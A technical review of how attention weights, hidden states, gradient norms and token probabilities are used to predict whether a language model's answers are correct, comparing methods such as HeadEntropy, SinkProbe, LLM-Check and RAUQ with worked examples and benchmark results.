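# Attention weights, gradient magnitudes and other internal signals as checks on a language model's reasoning

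## What can be read from a language model while it writes

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At every step it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and a sampling rule picks the next one. These probabilities require no extra computation and can be used to check whether an answer is right, but they are a weak guide because models often give high probability to wrong answers. The model also computes many intermediate values that never appear in the text, and researchers have proposed using some of them as a check. They measure how widely the model spreads its attention over the preceding text, how its internal vectors (hidden states) change from layer to layer, or how large certain derivatives are. An *internal signal* is any number that comes from a model's attention weights, hidden states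 or gradients. *Output confidence* is any score that uses only the next-token probabilities.

### One token through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes their parts in order. Qwen3-8B, an open transformer from Alibaba's Qwen team, has 36 layers, 32 attention heads in each layer and a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Its internal vectors are 4,096 numbers long (*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, 2026).

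The model first looks up the token in a table and replaces it with a vector, its embedding. The vector then passes through the layers. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, and both add their output to the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Its value after a particular layer is the hidden state for that layer and token position.

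The feed-forward block works on each position separately, so information can move between positions only through attention. For position $i$, an attention head compares a "query" vector $q_i$ with a "key" vector $k_j$ from every position $j$ up to and including $i$, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into shares:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

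The dimension of the query and key vectors is $d$. The shares $a_{ij}$ are the attention weights, which are never negative and sum to one for each position $i$. The head multiplies a transformed vector from each position by its weight, adds up the results and writes the sum into position $i$. Ferrando and colleagues point out that the weights do not reflect the size of the vectors they multiply, so a large weight does not guarantee a large effect.

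After the last layer, one more matrix converts the hidden state at the final position into logits, one score for each vocabulary entry. A second softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the sampling rule draws a token from them. A setting called temperature controls how often the rule picks a token other than the most probable one. The model then adds the new token to the text and repeats the process.

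For each token, a forward pass through Qwen3-8B produces 1,152 sets of attention weights, 36 hidden states totalling 147,456 numbers, and 151,669 probabilities. Newer designs have fewer attention weights to read. *ArchSpace* (2026) reports that only one in four Qwen3.5 layers has full attention, while the other three are Gated DeltaNet layers, which keep a running summary of the text instead of a weight for each earlier position. OLMo3 has attention weights in every layer, but in three out of four layers they cover only the last 4,096 tokens. A score tuned on Qwen3's attention weights may not work on either model.

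Gradients are not a by-product of the forward pass. A gradient is a list of derivatives, and computing it takes a backward pass, which applies the chain rule from the output back through the layers. It also takes two decisions: what to differentiate, and with respect to what. In training the first is a loss that measures how improbable the model made the correct next token, and the second is the model's parameters. When the model is in use nobody has the correct text, so something has to stand in for the loss. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, take the mean probability of the $T$ tokens in a finished answer and differentiate it with respect to all the parameters $\theta$:

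$$\bar g = \nabla_\theta \, \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, \theta)$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y_t$ the token at step $t$. For Qwen3-8B this vector would have about 8.2 billion entries, and its length $\lVert \bar g \rVert$ is the gradient norm. Other work differentiates the predicted token's logit with respect to the input embeddings, which measures how sensitive the prediction is to each word of the prompt. Both are "gradient magnitudes", and they measure quite different things.

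### Several attempts and one answer to return

Checks of this kind matter most when a model can try a question more than once. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school arithmetic problems. In one of them Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six. Half the people drink three cans each, two drink four, and one drinks five. The number left over is 36 − (9 + 8 + 5) = 14. Suppose a model samples five reasoning traces for this problem, a trace being the intermediate text before the final answer, with these invented probabilities:

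| Trace | Cans drunk | Answer | Mean token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 + 8 + 5 = 22 | 14 | 0.91 |
| B | 9 + 8 + 5 + 3 = 25 | 11 | 0.95 |
| C | 5 + 8 + 9 = 22 | 14 | 0.84 |
| D | 9 + 8 = 17 | 19 | 0.80 |
| E | 9 | 27 | 0.78 |

The stray 3 in trace B is a real mistake from the worked solution that Cobbe and colleagues print beside the problem. That solution gives 11 as the answer. They estimate that fewer than 2 percent of their problems contain serious errors. But "correct" in this literature always means that an answer matches somebody's label, so anyone who graded trace A against that solution would mark it wrong.

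Majority voting returns the most frequent final answer across several attempts. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the method and reported large gains over a single attempt. The method requires answers that a program can compare, which rules out essays and most code, and it fails whenever the most frequent answer is wrong.

Best-of-N selection scores each of N attempts and returns the one with the highest score. With mean token probability as the score, it picks trace B and the answer 11. *LATTS* (2025) uses the same name for a weighted vote, which adds up the scores of all the traces that reach each answer. That rule gives 14 a total of 1.75 against 0.95 for 11, so it gets the sodas problem right. Because the name is used for both methods, best-of-N results from different papers may not be comparable. A step-level version generates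 several candidates for the next step, keeps the best-scoring one and continues from there.

A verifier is anything that scores candidate solutions. Cobbe and colleagues built one by sampling 100 solutions to each training problem, labelling each solution by its final answer alone, and training a second model to predict the label. Using this verifier to choose among 100 new solutions helped about as much as making the generating model 30 times larger. Accuracy began to fall with more than 400 candidates, probably because a large enough search finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. Any signal used to select solutions carries the same risk.

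A verifier of this type, trained with labels only for final answers, is called an outcome reward model, while a process reward model scores every step. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) defines a trace's score as the product of its step scores, where each step score is the probability that the step is correct if the earlier ones are. If trace B had step scores of 0.98, 0.98, 0.10 and 0.95, the product would be about 0.09, so one bad step is enough to give the whole trace a low score. Reward models take a lot of compute, though. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) note in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* that they often need as many parameters as the model they judge, and that they become unreliable on unfamiliar material.

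*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) measures the accuracy lost to poor selection. The gap is the share of questions for which at least one of K attempts is correct, minus the share for which the selected attempt is correct. In the soda example, the first share is 1, and best-of-N with mean token probability makes the second 0. Internal signals are attractive because they might close some of this gap without a second large model.

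### Output confidence and its blind spot

The most direct confidence score is the probability of the whole answer, the product of its token probabilities. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this score and its variants. The product shrinks as text gets longer, so most users instead average the token probabilities or their logarithms. Perplexity, the exponential of the negative mean log-probability, ranks answers in the same order as the mean log-probability.

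Entropy takes in the whole distribution at each step and not just the chosen token:

$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{V} p_j \log p_j$$

with $V$ the vocabulary size. It is zero when one token has all the probability and reaches $\log V$ when all tokens are equally likely. Self-certainty, which Kang and colleagues proposed, measures how far the distribution lies from a uniform one:

$$-\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\big(V \, p(j \mid x, y_{<i})\big)$$

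for an answer of $n$ tokens. Every vocabulary entry counts equally here, so the score depends mostly on how close to zero the unlikely tokens fall.

Another check is to prompt the model to evaluate its own answer. In Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), the model first generates an answer and then estimates the probability that the answer is true, a score called P(True). A cruder version prompts the model to write the probability as a percentage in its output.

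Such scores are usually evaluated by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct item scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one. In the table, traces A and C are correct and B, D and E are not, which makes six pairs of one correct and one incorrect trace. A and C both score above D and E but below B, so four of the six pairs are ranked correctly and the AUROC is 0.67. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. It therefore doesn't measure calibration, which requires that answers with a confidence of 0.9 be right 90 percent of the time. Best-of-N still picked an incorrect trace, B, because it had the highest score. Published AUROC figures usually pool answers to many different questions, which is a different test from ranking several attempts at one question.

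Output confidence is informative by this measure. Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, report AUROCs for entropy on the small model Qwen3-1.7B of 0.79 on competition mathematics, 0.73 on the academic test MMLU-Pro and 0.64 on the trivia set TriviaQA. But it works poorly on confident errors, because a token's probability measures how predictable the token is after the text so far, including any mistake in that text. Once trace B contains the stray 3, the total of 25 and the answer 11 are highly predictable. Entropy depends on the preceding text in the same way. Averaging can also hide a low probability at the mistake itself. If 99 tokens have probability 0.95 and the faulty one has 0.30, the mean drops only from 0.95 to 0.94.

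Language models sometimes assign high probability to wrong answers, so low probability does not flag every error. *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference* (2026) tested whether models can tell that one sentence follows from another when the inference depends on small function words. Correct predictions tended to have higher probability, but three open models made 262, 96 and 214 wrong predictions with probability above 0.95. Most of these errors involved a few constructions that were generally difficult for the models.

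Self-certainty, which covers the whole distribution, works better than perplexity when there are many samples, but Kang and colleagues warn that some samples have "spuriously high confidence scores". On the MATH benchmark, with 64 attempts per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, picking the attempt with the highest self-certainty gave 56.7 percent accuracy, while majority voting gave 63.4 percent. Weighting the votes by self-certainty raised accuracy slightly, to 64.1 percent.

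Asking a model how confident it is looked promising in 2022, when Anthropic found that its larger models judged their own answers fairly well. But *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found little difference between models' confidence in their correct and incorrect answers. In a control experiment in *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), the experimenters replaced a wrong answer from the small model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with either the true answer or a different wrong one before the model stated its confidence. Confidence fell by a comparable amount in both cases, so it seems to depend on which answer the model had committed to. The frontier models in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), from six laboratories, routinely stated 90 to 100 percent confidence but were right far less often.

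Agreement between samples is more reliable. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of an on-device Apple model, agreement across five samples beat the best single-pass signal by 0.19 on trivia and 0.11 on GSM8K. However, repeated sampling multiplies the compute required and cannot expose an error that the model makes every time. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Flash questions that depend on a word's special local meaning and withheld the definition. Disagreement across ten samples separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.62, and 0.56 when the word was a common one with a new meaning.

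### What the probabilities might leave out

A language model's internals hold at least as much information as its output. The logits are a fixed function of the last layer's hidden state, so every output-confidence score is too, and many different combinations of attention patterns and lower-layer states could lead to the same probabilities. This is the first reason to examine the internals, but the architecture doesn't guarantee that the extra information is related to whether the output is correct.

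Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, give a reason to expect that attention weights can help reveal errors. In their example, a parent asks whether a feverish child of 24 kg can have a 500 mg aspirin tablet, and the model recommends half a tablet. The dose arithmetic is right, but the answer is dangerous because aspirin is linked to Reye's syndrome in feverish children. They hypothesize that training has sharpened the attention patterns behind weight-based dosing, while the patterns that would connect the child's weight to the warning remain diffuse. This difference might show in the attention weights even though the text reads fluently either way. Ghasemabadi and Niu start from a broader intuition that errors leave traces in how attention and hidden states develop over the whole generation, which a score for a single token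 would miss.

Gradients might help distinguish two causes of uncertainty that a token's probability alone cannot. A token may have a probability of 0.7 because the question allows several good answers, or because the model saw too little relevant training data to settle on one. In both cases, $p(1-p)$ is 0.21. Grünefeld and colleagues use the squared gradient norm to estimate how much $p$ would vary if the parameters were slightly different. This variation should be larger where data was scarce.

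These signals can't be used in raw form. A 500-token trace from Qwen3-8B produces 576,000 sets of attention weights, which a check has to reduce to one number. A training-free score does this with a fixed formula, such as an average over heads and tokens, and its designer must decide in advance whether high values count for or against the answer. The alternative is a probe, a small classifier that learns from labeled answers. *CrossHallu* (2026), for example, collects hidden-state, attention and probability features for each token in one pass and joins them into a single input for a classifier.

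### Three claims about a signal

A signal may *predict correctness*, meaning that across many questions with one answer each, right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. That would be enough to decide which answers a person should double-check.

A signal may *rank attempts at one question*, which in the soda example means putting A or C above B. A signal can predict correctness without being able to do this. If it tracked only how hard a question is, it could separate easy questions from hard ones very well and still give all five traces the same score.

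An internal signal may also *describe the reasoning*, for instance by showing that the model reached 22 by adding the three groups rather than by guessing a plausible total. Predicting correct answers well is poor evidence that a signal does this, because some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, as Cobbe and colleagues observed. For example, a trace that left out the last person and also miscounted the cans as 31 would end with 31 − 17 = 14 and be labeled "correct". Nothing in such labels would train a probe to give that trace a low score. Claims about reasoning need evidence other than the final answer, such as the effect of altering one internal component.

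All of these methods need access to the model's weights, or at least to the machine that runs it. Commercial services generally return only text and sometimes a few token probabilities, and the *Qwen3 Technical Report* noted in 2025 that most leading models were still proprietary. Published tests therefore use open models, mostly small ones. Ostmeier and colleagues used five models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and Ghasemabadi and Niu used models with up to 20 billion. Outside researchers cannot compute these signals on the largest models, though the companies that build them could.

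## How widely attention is spread, and what that says about correctness

One way to reduce a model's attention weights to a single number is to measure how evenly each head spreads its weight. Ostmeier and colleagues built a score of this kind, HeadEntropy, which needs no labeled answers. They based it on a short derivation that links the spread of a head's attention to how easily further training would change it. The derivation is correct, but it gives much weaker support for using the score to tell right answers from wrong ones, and other researchers have found signals that point the opposite way.

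### Measures of spread

Entropy applies to attention weights just as it does to next-token probabilities. For a head with weights $a_1, \dots, a_n$ on $n$ positions, the attention entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j \log a_j$$

The 2-Rényi entropy gives large weights more influence:

$$H_2 = -\log \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j^2$$

If a head divides its weight equally among $k$ positions and ignores the rest, both entropies equal $\log k$. HeadEntropy uses a rescaled version of the second, $1 - \sum_j a_j^2$, which is the same as $1 - \exp(-H_2)$. It is the chance that two positions drawn at random according to the weights would be different ones. With four tokens and natural logarithms, the three measures look like this:

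| Attention weights | $H$ | $H_2$ | $1 - \sum a_j^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0, 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.75 |

In the top row, the squares are 0.9409 and three times 0.0001. They add up to 0.9412, which leaves 0.0588.

### From spread to sensitivity

A head computes a raw score $x_i$ for each position, and the softmax turns these scores into weights $p_i$. The Jacobian of the softmax is the table of derivatives that gives the change in every weight when any score changes slightly. Raising a position's own score raises its weight at the rate

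$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial x_i} = p_i(1 - p_i)$$

and raising another position's score lowers it:

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial x_j} = -p_i p_j \qquad (i \neq j)$$

In matrix form this is $J = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, so

$$\mathrm{tr}(J) = \sum_i p_i(1 - p_i) = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2 = 1 - \exp(-H_2)$$

The spread of a head's attention therefore determines the trace exactly, so no backward pass is needed. Because $J$ has no negative eigenvalues, a small trace rules out a large response to any small change in the scores. If the first token's score rises by 0.1, its weight rises by about 0.019 in the uniform head but only 0.003 in the sharp head.

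Ostmeier and colleagues hypothesize that a correct answer depends on associations that training has reinforced. They call the attention patterns behind those associations settled, meaning that training has already shaped them and more of it would barely change them. They take a diffuse pattern, which more training could still change, as a sign that the answer has little support in the training data. Checking that support directly would require searching the training text for every answer, and that text is not available for most models.

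They tested part of the hypothesis on five saved copies of a small open model, OLMo-2-1B, from different stages of its training. They ran each copy on 1,000 TriviaQA questions with the correct answers attached, and recorded the answer's probability and each head's trace. For each step from one copy to the next, they ranked the questions by the change in the answer's probability, from largest gain to largest loss. They called the top tenth "learned" and the bottom tenth "unlearned", and used the other 80 percent as a control group. At all four steps the trace on learned questions fell below that of the control group, by 0.0035 on average (p = 1.8 × 10⁻¹²), and it fell further the more the model had learned.

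The effect is consistent but very small on a scale from 0 to 1. The trace for unlearned questions also stayed level with the control group, so it changed when the model acquired an answer but not when it lost one. Because every text in the experiment contained the correct answer, the result cannot show that wrong answers have a higher trace.

### How well HeadEntropy predicts correct answers

HeadEntropy computes the trace for every head and token, averages it over the tokens of one part of the text (the question, the reasoning trace or the answer), and then averages over all heads. It negates the result so that a higher score means the answer is more likely to be correct. This sign follows from the hypothesis, so the designers did not need results to choose it. The calculation adds less than 1 percent to the computation needed to generate the answer.

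The main experiment covered five models and five benchmarks: TriviaQA, HotpotQA (questions that require facts from several passages), MedMCQA (medical multiple choice), FEVER (claims to check against evidence) and MATH. Each model gave one answer per question with almost no randomness, so the experiment tests whether the score predicts correctness, not whether it can rank several attempts. HeadEntropy's mean AUROC was 0.736. Among competitors that need no training, the closest was the attention score from LLM-Check, which uses each token's attention to itself and reached 0.685. The model's stated confidence reached 0.655 and token entropy 0.646. HeadEntropy's highest AUROC was 0.879 on MATH, where the attention score reached 0.882, and its lowest was 0.632 on FEVER.

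The results by model are less even:

| Score | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeadEntropy | 0.815 | 0.821 | 0.800 | 0.733 | 0.536 |
| LLM-Check attention score | 0.769 | 0.743 | 0.691 | 0.740 | 0.501 |
| Token entropy | 0.580 | 0.628 | 0.576 | 0.706 | 0.723 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, HeadEntropy is barely better than guessing, while token entropy works well. Three of the five models are from the Qwen3 family. If each model family counted equally, HeadEntropy would average about 0.69 and token entropy about 0.67, so most of HeadEntropy's advantage over token entropy comes from Qwen3.

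Ostmeier and colleagues leave the Llama result open, noting that this model, unlike the other four, writes no reasoning trace before its answer. Their handling of long outputs may also have contributed. They stopped generation at 768 tokens and removed the cut-off outputs from the probes' training data but not from the evaluation data, where a trace that stops before the answer counts as wrong. On MedMCQA, where HeadEntropy had its largest lead over the attention score, the traces of the two smaller Qwen3 models averaged more than 500 tokens. Some of the AUROC there could come from distinguishing finished outputs from unfinished ones. This would rarely be possible with Llama, because its answers are short.

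Llama's attention does contain information about correctness. A probe that takes each head's attention spread as a separate input reached 0.879 on TriviaQA with this model. Wider spread probably goes with wrong answers in some heads and correct answers in others, so a plain average cancels the two effects. If so, the direction the hypothesis predicts does not hold for every head.

Across all models, the probe averaged 0.867 when its training and test questions came from the same dataset, about the same as a probe on hidden states (0.868). On a dataset it had not been trained on, its score fell by 0.131 and it did no better than the untrained average, so labeled examples help only when they resemble the test questions. The hidden-state probe's score fell further. According to the abstract, HeadEntropy without training equals a hidden-state probe out of domain, but that probe scores only 0.62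 in the appendix. In the detailed results, untrained HeadEntropy nearly ties with HeadEntropy's own probe instead.

### What the trace leaves out

The trace describes how the weights respond to a change in the scores. How much training would actually change them also depends on the gradient that reaches the head, and Ostmeier and colleagues concede that they do not measure it. If $g_i$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to weight $p_i$, the chain rule gives

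$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} = p_i\Big(g_i - \sum_j p_j g_j\Big)$$

If all four $g_i$ are equal in the uniform head with four tokens, every term in the bracket is zero and training does not change the head, although its trace is at the maximum of 0.75. If the loss in the sharp head depends strongly on the second token, with $g = (0, 100, 0, 0)$, the derivatives for the first two scores are about −0.97 and 0.99, so training changes the head strongly although its trace is 0.06. The trace omits $g$, but gradient norms, which a later section covers, include it.

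A head can also be diffuse because some tasks require information from many positions, and a head that has learned to average over them may be as stable as one that picks out a single word. A head that attends sharply to the wrong word has a small Jacobian too, which makes the mistake harder to correct through training. So sharp attention alone doesn't show whether a head has learned the right pattern or is stuck on a wrong one.

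Context length also limits the trace, which cannot exceed $1 - 1/n$ with $n$ positions. An even spread over 26 tokens, the average length of a TriviaQA question in the experiment, gives 0.96, and one over HotpotQA's 1,242 tokens gives 0.999. The limit matters most at the start of a text, where the second token's trace can be at most 0.5. In long texts, the trace hardly separates a head that spreads its weight evenly over 100 positions (0.99) from one that spreads it over 1,000 (0.999), whereas their entropies are 4.6 and 6.9.

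Answer length is itself related to correctness. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, van Dijk (2026) used the length of the generated answer as the only score on TriviaQA with Llama-3.2-3B and got an AUROC of 0.36. Ranking shorter answers higher instead gives 0.64. Van Dijk treats this as a weak correlation, but it is about as good as token entropy was on average in the HeadEntropy experiment. Any attention measure that rises with length could pick up some of the same information, so a fair test would compare answers of similar length.

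### Attention sinks

Many heads give most of their weight to a token with little meaning, usually the first token of the text, which marks the beginning of the sequence. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks. In its review of the subject, *BOS Summary* (2026) includes the common explanation that a sink works as an implicit "no-op", an operation that does nothing. A head's weights have to add up to one even when the head has nothing useful to contribute, and the sink is a harmless place to put them.

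A large attention weight has little effect if the vector it multiplies, called the value vector, is short. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) points out that sinks such as the beginning marker tend to have short value vectors. Suppose the 0.97 weight in the four-token example falls on a sink with a value vector of length 0.1, while the other three vectors have length 10. The sink then contributes a vector of length 0.097, and each of the others contributes one of length 0.1. The head looks settled on one token because its trace is 0.06, but most of its output comes from the other three. HeadEntropy's average includes every such head and counts it as evidence for a correct answer.

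Binkowski and colleagues built a detector, SinkProbe, from attention sinks. They compute a sink score for each token and head, roughly the average weight that the token receives from the rest of the text. They then keep the highest few scores in each head, regardless of which tokens they belong to, and use them to fit a logistic regression on labeled answers. On seven datasets and four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, SinkProbe had AUROCs between about 0.76 and 0.90 and beat the other attention-based detectors in 23 of 28 cases. The margins were mostly around 1 percent, so the main finding is that quite different summaries of the same attention weights perform about equally well when a probe is trained on labeled answers.

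The highest-scoring sink in a head was almost always in the prompt. Lower-ranked sinks were more often in the answer, especially on GSM8K, and adding a few of them improved detection noticeably. Most were whitespace, punctuation or formatting markers. When Binkowski and colleagues forced the regression to use as few inputs as possible, it kept between 1 and 4 percent of the sink scores. Many of these were in the middle layers, where the heads' outputs were also larger for wrong answers than for right ones. From this they infer that the informative sinks are the ones with long value vectors, which affect the computation, though the two patterns don't match in some layers. *BOS Summary* cites other recent work in which the sink also encodes information about the whole text that shapes the output.

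Binkowski and colleagues' interpretation conflicts with HeadEntropy's. They associate wrong answers with attention shifting from being spread across the input to concentrating on a few uninformative tokens, after which the model relies on what it learned in training. On that view, a head with sharply concentrated attention can be a warning sign. Neither group tested whether altering the attention weights changed the answers, and Binkowski and colleagues state that their evidence is only correlational.

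### Concentration as a warning sign

Van Dijk reached a similar result with a measure that is almost the same as attention entropy. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. For a head's weights and a uniform distribution over the same $T$ tokens, it reduces to

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log T - H$$

The sharp four-token head has a divergence of 1.39 − 0.17 = 1.22, and the uniform head has zero. Subtracting the entropy from $\log T$ doesn't remove the effect of length, because the maximum divergence is also $\log T$.

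Van Dijk averaged the divergence over the answer tokens for each head and trained a probe on these averages. For three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, the probe's AUROC was 0.84 to 0.85 on TriviaQA, 0.89 to 0.91 on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), and 0.78 to 0.80 on HotpotQA. On GSM8K it ranged from 0.77 for Llama-3.2-3B to 0.95 for Qwen3-4B.

Van Dijk compared the most extreme divergences in correct and incorrect answers and found very high concentration more often in the incorrect ones, whereas HeadEntropy would score such concentration as favorable. Both findings can be true, because HeadEntropy's is about an average over heads and tokens and van Dijk's is about rare extremes. But together they rule out simply treating sharp attention as a sign of a correct answer. Van Dijk also warns against reading a high divergence in a particular head as a sign of error.

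The probe does little to show which heads matter. On TriviaQA, removing the 50 heads with the largest coefficients raised the AUROC slightly, from 0.858 to 0.872, so many other heads contain the same information. The probe never chose the same head for all four datasets, and no head position recurred in all three models. Van Dijk also suggests that the signal is strongest on factual words, because 73 percent of the words in the top 1 percent for divergence were names. This evidence is thin, since the top 1 percent of 1,445 words is only about 15 words, and names made up 67 percent of the whole sample.

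Van Dijk also tested the probe on attention spread over the prompt alone, before the model had generated anything. It still reached an AUROC of 0.77, against 0.87 for the answer tokens alone. A large part of the signal therefore reflects the question and would be identical for all five attempts at the sodas problem. Only the rest could help rank the attempts, and an AUROC computed over different questions doesn't measure how much the rest contributes.

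### A token's attention to itself

The LLM-Check attention score is older than these measures and, despite its name, doesn't measure spread. Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Check*, started from the determinant of a head's whole attention matrix. Tokens cannot attend to later tokens, so all entries above the diagonal are zero and the determinant is the product of the diagonal entries $a_{ii}$, each token's attention to itself. Taking logarithms and averaging over the $m$ tokens gives

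$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log a_{ii}$$

which they then combine across the heads of a layer. A token that puts 0.97 of its weight on itself adds −0.03 to the sum. One that puts 0.97 on the first token and 0.01 on itself adds −4.6. The trace of the softmax Jacobian can be the same in both cases.

Sriramanan and colleagues used the score to detect false statements in text. With Llama-2-7B as the scoring model, it reached an AUROC of 0.72 on human-annotated passages, compared with 0.53 for perplexity. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 percent of the accurate passages, it caught only 15 percent of the inaccurate ones. On RAGTruth, a set of summaries with their source documents, AUROCs were between 0.54 and 0.64. Performance varied a lot between layers, and the 0.72 is for layer 21.

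Later measurements of how well the score works differ, even on a single model, Llama-3.1-8B. Ostmeier and colleagues got an average of 0.50 with the layer fixed at 80 percent of the model's depth. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025) reports roughly 0.50 to 0.65 on six question sets, and Binkowski and colleagues report 0.66 to 0.77 on seven. The choice of layers, prompts and grading evidently matters as much as the choice of signal, and HeadEntropy's lead of 0.05 over the attention score is smaller than the gap between these measurements.

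Studies disagree on whether high or low scores indicate hallucination. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) treats high self-attention as a sign of coherent reasoning and low self-attention as a possible sign of hallucination. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues, 2025) reports higher scores for hallucinations. Binkowski and colleagues partly explain low scores by noting that attention given to a sink is not available for the diagonal, so strong sinks lower the score. They also show that the better-performing features in the spectral paper, which reached 0.78 to 0.87 with a trained probe, each equal a token's sink score minus its attention to itself. The probe learns from labels how much weight to give each feature.

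Yeats and colleagues tested what affects the attention score by changing one property of an answer at a time. Starting from texts such as "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438", they made the number wrong, swapped in a different question, added a "maybe" or cut the sentence short. They ran the texts through Llama-3.1-8B and always reported the result from the best layer. Across arithmetic, dates and word counting together, the score detected irrelevant answers with an AUROC of 0.96, but wrong numbers with only 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the size of the error. Wrong numbers were easier to detect within a single subject, with an AUROC of up to 0.86 for arithmetic and 0.75 for dates, because the typical score differed more between subjects than between right and wrong answers.

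Comparing each answer with its neighbors removed most of this difference. The experimenters replaced the number with six nearby numbers, computed the score for all of them, and measured how many standard deviations the original lay from the average. The AUROC for the smallest errors rose from 0.55 to 0.89. This is closer to ranking attempts than anything else in this line of work, since it compares different answers to the same question. But the experimenters wrote the competing answers themselves, and the method needs a known answer position, a way to produce plausible alternatives, and a forward pass for each one. It would be much harder to apply to a reasoning trace or a proof.

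### When the evidence is in the prompt

Attention spread seems most informative when the prompt contains the evidence for the answer. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) measured the entropy of the last answer token's attention in the first, middle and last layers of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On HaluEval-QA, which supplies a relevant passage with each question, first-layer entropy gave AUROCs of 0.94 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.90 for Mistral-7B and 0.87 for Qwen2.5-7B. On TruthfulQA, FEVER and a set of simple true and false statements, none of which came with a passage, the best of the three layers gave AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.77.

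Aiersilan's explanation is that attention concentrates on the relevant words when the passage supports the answer and spreads out when it doesn't. But the first layer works best, which suggests that the method detects something simpler than reasoning. That layer's attention weights depend only on the tokens' embeddings and positions, before any information has passed between tokens, so they can reflect whether the answer repeats words from the passage but not whether the passage implies it. The result could also look the same if correct and false answers differed in length or tended to end in different kinds of token. The answers came from the benchmark, not the models, so the experiment shows that attention differs between true and false text that a model reads. The same difference may not appear when the model makes its own errors.

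Lookback Lens, a detector by Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, uses the same idea more directly by comparing attention to the supplied context with attention to the model's own text.

Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, combine attention with output confidence. They build on an earlier method, RAUQ, which passes uncertainty along from token to token. The confidence $c_t$ in token $t$ is a mixture of the token's own probability and the confidence in the token before it, weighted by the attention between the two:

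$$c_t = \alpha\, p_t + (1 - \alpha)\, a_{t,t-1}\, c_{t-1}$$

In each layer, RAUQ uses the head that attends most to the preceding token. It averages $-\log c_t$ over the answer, where $c_t$ is the confidence in token $t$, and takes the highest layer average as the uncertainty. A probable token can therefore receive a lower confidence if it follows a doubtful one, which addresses the failure of token probabilities to reflect an earlier mistake.

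The clearest gain was on prompts that contradict themselves and so have no correct answer. With Qwen2.5-7B, RAUQ had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with about 0.50 for perplexity and 0.51 for token entropy. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, had an AUROC of 0.47 because the model tended to give the same unsupported answer each time. Hajji and colleagues raised RAUQ's result to 0.72 by replacing $a_{t,t-1}$ with the average attention to either all prompt tokens or all earlier tokens.

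That improvement is hard to credit to attention. A head's weights sum to one, so their average over $m$ prompt tokens cannot exceed $1/m$. With a 300-token passage, the second term is at most a third of a percent of the previous confidence, and the formula reduces to little more than $\alpha p_t$. Hajji and colleagues attribute the nearly identical results of the two variants to the low attention values. The repeated factor $\alpha$ may also make the score vary with the length of the answer, depending on how the calculation treats the first token. They chose $\alpha$ to maximize AUROC on several of the benchmarks they reported, including this one. The original RAUQ is better evidence that attention contributes something, since the weight on a single preceding token can be large.

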